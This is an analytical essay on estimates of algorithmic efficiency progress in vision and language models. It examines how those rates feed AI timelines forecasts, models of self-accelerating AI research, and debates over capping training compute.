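With this kind of innovation, measured progress can continue after invention has stopped. Suppose everyone adopts the Transformer in one year and then only increases compute. Each new model saves more compute relative to an LSTM of equal performance, so a regression with a term for the year shows steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parts for each piece of text. As compute grows, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

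Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale they associate with 2023, and accounted for a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two scale-dependent changes, the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

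These totals depend on extrapolating at least four orders of magnitude beyond the training runs, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents changes by 25%, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when the curves are held fixed at 10^16 operations, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when the same change is made another way. An abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gave 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The evidence supports the growing advantage within the measured range much better than it supports any total for 2023.

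Regressions have trouble detecting this pattern. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the effect of scale could change over time. These predicted models left out of the fit almost as well as the version with a fixed effect did, so the data could not show which was right. When they assumed that switching to a Transformer lowered error by a fixed percentage, they estimated a 7.2-fold saving in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a 352-fold saving for a similar change.

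It is unclear how far any of this applies to vision. The Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks when Dosovitskiy and colleagues added training images, so its advantage depends on data, but their result doesn't show how the advantage changes with compute. Measuring that would require training both kinds of network on the same images, with equal compute budgets, at several scales. If the advantage does grow with compute, the nine-month figure overstates what the newest methods offered to laboratories with small compute budgets and understates what they offered to those with the largest.

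### What later estimates add

Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about eight months for language models, which is similar to the vision result. This makes it less likely that the vision result was a peculiarity of ImageNet. But Erdil and Besiroglu also co-wrote that study, and its method follows theirs, so a bias in the method could affect both estimates.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found another way to largely separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, then compared models of different sizes within the same family, where the developer had used the same algorithms and data. They had only three suitable families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Two families implied that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls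 4-fold or 5-fold a year, and the third implied 20-fold. The method also assumes that better algorithms bring the same gains at every level of compute.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who led both of these studies, gave a personal best guess in an Epoch AI newsletter. The guess includes gains from better data and from post-training, the further training that makes a basic language model more useful. Ho adds that the guess might change from day to day.

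| Source | Field | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Recent language models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Language models, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

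The higher figures concern other systems and count more kinds of improvement, so they are not evidence that progress in vision accelerated. Ho thinks much of the measured progress in language models may come from better data, such as carefully filtered or artificially generated text, and much from innovations whose benefits grow with compute, but is not sure that either fully explains the numbers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in text collections with improvements in model design since 2019. It also found a large role for data, though it calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. Differences in data affect the vision estimate less, since the many models trained only on ImageNet all used the same pictures.

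Estimates can also agree while measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months for language models. The second comes from a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third from the falling price of using open models. The first two concern the cost of training a model and the third the cost of running one, so their agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is right. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the nine-month estimate and several later ones to model whether AI could speed up its own development. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, more than those of any other input to that model.

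Ho doubts that several approaches would all find rapid progress by coincidence. This is a reasonable argument that the gain is more than a few per cent a year, but it is little help in choosing between 2-fold and 10-fold a year. Most of the approaches use public models and uncertain compute figures, and assume that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and that gains don't depend on scale. Adding more such estimates can reduce random error without correcting a bias they share.

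Hernandez and Brown's experiments are a more independent check for vision, and they gave a doubling time almost twice as long as the regression estimate of nine months. They also found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years, a doubling every six months, so the same method showed much faster progress in text than in images. The regressions give nearly equal doubling times, nine months for images and eight for text. The translation result compares only two systems over a short period, but it is a reason not to treat the similarity of the two regression estimates as strong confirmation of either.

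## How to use the estimate in a timelines forecast

One common way to forecast when AI will reach some level of ability is to guess how much training compute that level requires and work out when developers will have enough. Better algorithms bring the date forward. A forecaster can include them by working in effective compute:

1. Estimate the compute of the largest training run in a base year.
2. Choose a requirement, meaning the compute the target would take with the base year's algorithms.
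3. Express the gap between the two in OOM.
4. Add the yearly growth of physical compute to the yearly gain from algorithms, both in OOM.
5. Divide the gap by this sum to get the number of years.

Epoch AI assumed a cost of $61 million for the largest training run in 2023 and hardware that delivers 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, which comes to about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Suppose the requirement is 100,000 times that (a gap of 5 OOM) and physical compute grows fourfold a year (0.6 OOM). Tadepalli uses a 2024 estimate of 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 OOM, for the growth of the largest training runs. The table gives the result for Erdil and Besiroglu's average doubling time and for both ends of their 95% interval.

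| Doubling time from algorithms | Algorithms (OOM per year) | Total (OOM per year) | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55 months | 1.02 | 1.62 | 3.1 |
| 8.95 months | 0.40 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25.40 months | 0.14 | 0.74 | 6.7 |
| No progress | 0 | 0.60 | 8.3 |

The doubling time varies sevenfold across the interval, but the time until the compute requirement is met varies only about twofold, because physical compute keeps growing in every case. The requirement itself matters more, since raising it by another 5 OOM would double every figure in the last column. Nobody knows to within a few OOM how much compute an AI system that has never been built would need.

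The recipe also assumes that yearly gains compound. If one year's invention saves compute only on small models and the next year's only on large ones, no model gets the product of the two savings. This problem gets worse the further ahead one forecasts.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach model

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast of this kind for transformative AI, which it defines as AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Every input is a probability distribution instead of a single number. A computer draws a value for each input, projects them forward and repeats this many times. In each simulation, transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when

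A × I × F > T

A is the gain from algorithms since 2022, I is the money spent on the largest training run, F is the number of operations per dollar and T is the requirement. The probability for a given year is the share of simulations that have passed the threshold by then.

The requirement comes from the Direct Approach, a method by Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu. It uses a scaling law for language models to estimate how much training a model would need before a human judge could no longer easily tell its work from an expert's. The judge may read between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a range that Epoch AI anchored to the length of a scientific paper. Human judges are slower than an ideal one, which lowers the requirement. The slowdown factor has a median of 53, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the most subjective in the model. Because the method gives an upper bound,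 Epoch AI then moved the whole distribution two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 operations, so a requirement of 10^32 would become 10^30.

For algorithms, the model starts from the vision estimate of 0.4 OOM a year and makes two adjustments:

- **Transfer.** A multiplier allows for faster or slower progress on transformative AI than on computer vision. Its median is about 0.66, which lowers 0.4 OOM a year to about 0.27 and lengthens the doubling time from 9 months to between 13 and 14. The distribution is wide enough to leave a one-in-five chance that progress is faster than in vision.
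- **A cap.** Total gains from algorithms can't exceed a limit with a median of about 5 OOM. At 0.27 OOM a year, reaching that limit would take about 20 years, so the cap mostly affects the later part of the forecast.

Both distributions come from polls of Epoch AI's staff, so the rate used in the forecast depends as much on their informed guesses as on the starting rate from the paper.

The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029. It projects spending and hardware from 2023. Epoch AI did not present the forecast as its overall view, and noted that simple extrapolations can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines.

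According to the page's changelog, the model's rate of algorithmic progress also came from a staff poll until 31 July 2023, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. Epoch AI then replaced this with a figure based on the vision paper. In October it revised the interval from 0.21–0.65 to 0.244–0.775 without explaining why.

The technical appendix still lists a normal distribution with a mean of 0.550 and a standard deviation of 0.156, which gives the same 80% interval as the old poll, 0.35 to 0.75. It also still lists the spending growth that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix will therefore get faster algorithmic progress and slower spending growth than the main text describes. With the median transfer multiplier, starting from 0.55 instead of 0.4 adds about 0.7 OOM by 2029. That is a fivefold difference in effective compute, but less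 than a year's total growth at the rates in the example above.

### Aschenbrenner's hundredfold gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a less formal forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay in his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He cites Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that compute efficiency improved by roughly half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021, and concludes that after four years the same performance takes about 100 times less compute.

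The paper's central estimate, a doubling of efficiency every 8.95 months, gives a smaller gain of about 41-fold in four years. The ends of the interval give gains of 3.7-fold and roughly 11,800-fold. The paper's coefficients imply a slightly faster rate, 2.7-fold a year, but even that gives only about 57-fold.

Rounding 0.4 OOM a year up to 0.5 matters little for the date. Over four years it adds about 0.4 OOM, which is less than five months of progress if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year. Leaving out the paper's interval matters more, since it spans about 3.5 OOM over the same period. Aschenbrenner gives his own range for algorithmic gains between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, 1 to 3 OOM with a best guess of 2. His range is narrower than the paper's, but he also draws on estimates for language models and on the falling price of using them. For physical compute, he considers a gain of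 2 OOM very likely and 3 plausible. His best guess for the total is about 5 OOM, which depends on both the higher compute figure and the rounded-up rate for algorithms.

He applies no discount for moving from vision to language, because Epoch AI had found a similar rate for text. He separately counts "unhobbling", his term for changes such as tools and further training that make an existing model more useful. A measure of training efficiency on ImageNet would miss these changes. He expects algorithmic progress to slow after the early 2030s, because spending and the number of researchers can't keep growing so fast.

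### Models of self-accelerating research

Several economists and forecasters have used the vision estimate to study whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own development without extra hardware. The answer depends on the returns to research, which Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define as r, where doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each round of improvement speeds up the next, and slows down if r is below 1.

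Estimating r requires the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimated r separately for vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. Tadepalli lists their estimates as 1.26 for vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models. He also lists a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which he says is based on computer vision.

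Both vision estimates of r are a little above 1, but both ranges include values below 1. If efficiency and effort grow steadily, r is proportional to the rate of algorithmic progress, so replacing a nine-month doubling time with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months would lower an r of 1.26 to about 0.7. The data on effort are also weak, because paper counts in one field leave out ideas that came from another. And researchers who have only a single average rate of progress must assume that the pace was constant.

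Ho and Whitfill also point out that research needs compute for experiments. In one simple version of their model, compute contributes about two-thirds of the research input, and AI workers can replace only the human part. The returns that matter for self-acceleration are then a third as large, which puts the vision estimate at about 0.4 and all their other estimates below 1.

Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, has two conditions for lasting acceleration. AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and it must get more efficient at the tasks it already does. For efficiency he averages four yearly growth rates, expressed in natural logarithms:

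| Source of the rate | Rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prices for using language models, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Compute to train vision models (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 1/6 |

Tadepalli gives the most weight to the falling prices because the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on the cost of using a model. The other rates are about the cost of training a model, and Tadepalli uses them to check the price estimate, which comes from few models over a short period.

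The weighted average is 0.92, the same as the vision rate, so dropping the vision estimate and rescaling the other weights would barely change the result. Changing the vision estimate would have a larger effect, even though its weight is only one-sixth. Tadepalli divides 0.92 by the growth of research staff, 0.86, to get efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. A 16-month doubling time for vision would lower the returns to 0.99, and the ends of the paper's interval would give about 0.95 and 1.29.

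Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he does not treat that share as the probability of the event. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 11% for the growth of research staff, the next most important input. An acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. An error in the algorithmic rate shifts a date by a few years in the simple recipe, but here it can change whether there is an acceleration at all.

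### Whether to discount for transfer

In her 2020 forecast, which Epoch AI names as the most similar to its own, Ajeya Cotra assumed slower progress, lengthening Hernandez and Brown's doubling time from 16 months to about two and a half years. She did so because large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so progress towards one has to come through substitutes such as image and language tests. Such a model may also require separate advances in vision, language and movement, where a gain in one does little for the others.

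One of the vision paper's authors also expected progress to be slower towards general AI than on ImageNet, partly because researchers tune their methods to the benchmark. ImageNet also gives quick feedback, since researchers can try an idea, see the score and adjust. This takes much longer when no test measures the goal well. The author thought a discount was justified but considered Cotra's halving unprincipled, and advised against using a point estimate of around one doubling a year in a timelines forecast.

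Research on other algorithms supports assuming a wide range for algorithmic progress at least as much as it supports assuming a lower average. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a comparison of programs for two closely related kinds of optimisation problem, which found that algorithms became about 9 times faster for one and 50 times faster for the other. They also cite a survey of textbooks and research papers that found little or no improvement in around half of algorithm families. Since progress differs so much between similar problems, a forecaster can hardly know the right multiplier for a task as broad as transformative AI.

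In the example with a 5 OOM gap, Epoch AI's median multiplier of 0.66 lengthens the forecast from 5.0 to 5.8 years, and halving the rate lengthens it to 6.2. Cotra's own figure gives 6.9 years.

Part of the original reason for discounting the estimate no longer applies. Today's leading systems grew out of language models, and direct estimates of algorithmic progress in those models, such as the ones in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, are no slower than the vision rate. A forecaster can start from these estimates instead of extrapolating from images to text. The forecaster still has to extrapolate from benchmarks to broadly useful work, and the vision and language estimates may share biases. It is reasonable to multiply the language estimates by a factor that is probably below 1 but might be above it, as in Epoch AI's model, and to report how much the forecast date depends on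 that factor.

### Whether the rate would survive a halt in compute growth

Some proposals to slow AI would forbid training runs above a certain size. The finding that algorithms mattered about as much as compute seems to imply that such a ban would only roughly double the time to a given capability, because the algorithmic half of progress would continue. In the example, if physical compute is frozen, the gap closes in 12.4 years instead of 5.0 at the central estimate. The interval widens from 3.1–6.7 years to 4.9–35 years, because the result then depends entirely on the uncertain algorithmic rate.

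This calculation assumes that algorithms would improve as fast without compute growth as with it. Critics object that the regression cannot establish this, because it compares old and new methods at equal compute, but the new methods came out of years of experiments on ever larger computers. On this view, ideas are plentiful, and researchers need compute to find out which ones work. For instance, the shortcut connections that made ResNets successful had forerunners decades earlier, but nobody could exploit them with the machines of the time. The critics conclude that algorithmic progress would stall if compute stopped growing.

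Defenders of the first view reply that researchers could still experiment under a ban on large runs, because small runs would remain legal. Researchers mostly test new designs in many small runs and extrapolate the results, so they have a good idea of how a large run will turn out before they start it. The chips for small runs would also keep getting cheaper.

Later research has not settled the dispute. Josephson (2025) found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A commenter on the paper replied that the Transformer and two other major advances in the study first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 operations, which is roughly an hour's work for one modern chip and about seven orders of magnitude below the largest training runs. Large runs were evidently not needed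 to discover these ideas. But the ideas are famous because they later succeeded at scale, and many others may have looked promising in small experiments and then failed at scale.

Another reason to expect a slowdown is that some methods' advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. A cap on run size would stop that growth, so part of the measured rate of progress would disappear even if researchers kept inventing at the same pace. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of that research, concludes that efficiency gains of this kind require continued investment in compute.

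The effect also depends on which research input stops growing. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the natural log of OpenAI's compute has recently grown by 1.3 a year, and that of its staff by 0.85. If compute counts for two-thirds of the research input, the total grows by about 1.15 a year. Freezing all research compute while staff kept growing would reduce this to about 0.28, so algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about a quarter of its previous rate. At a quarter of the vision rate, closing the 5 OOM gap would take about 50 years instead of 12. Banning only the largest runs should slow progress less, because it would leave most small experiments untouched.

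The dispute over how much compute growth contributed to algorithmic progress matters little for a forecast in which compute keeps growing, because the historical rate already includes that contribution. But keeping the nine-month doubling time in a forecast where compute growth pauses means assuming that compute growth contributed nothing. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms.
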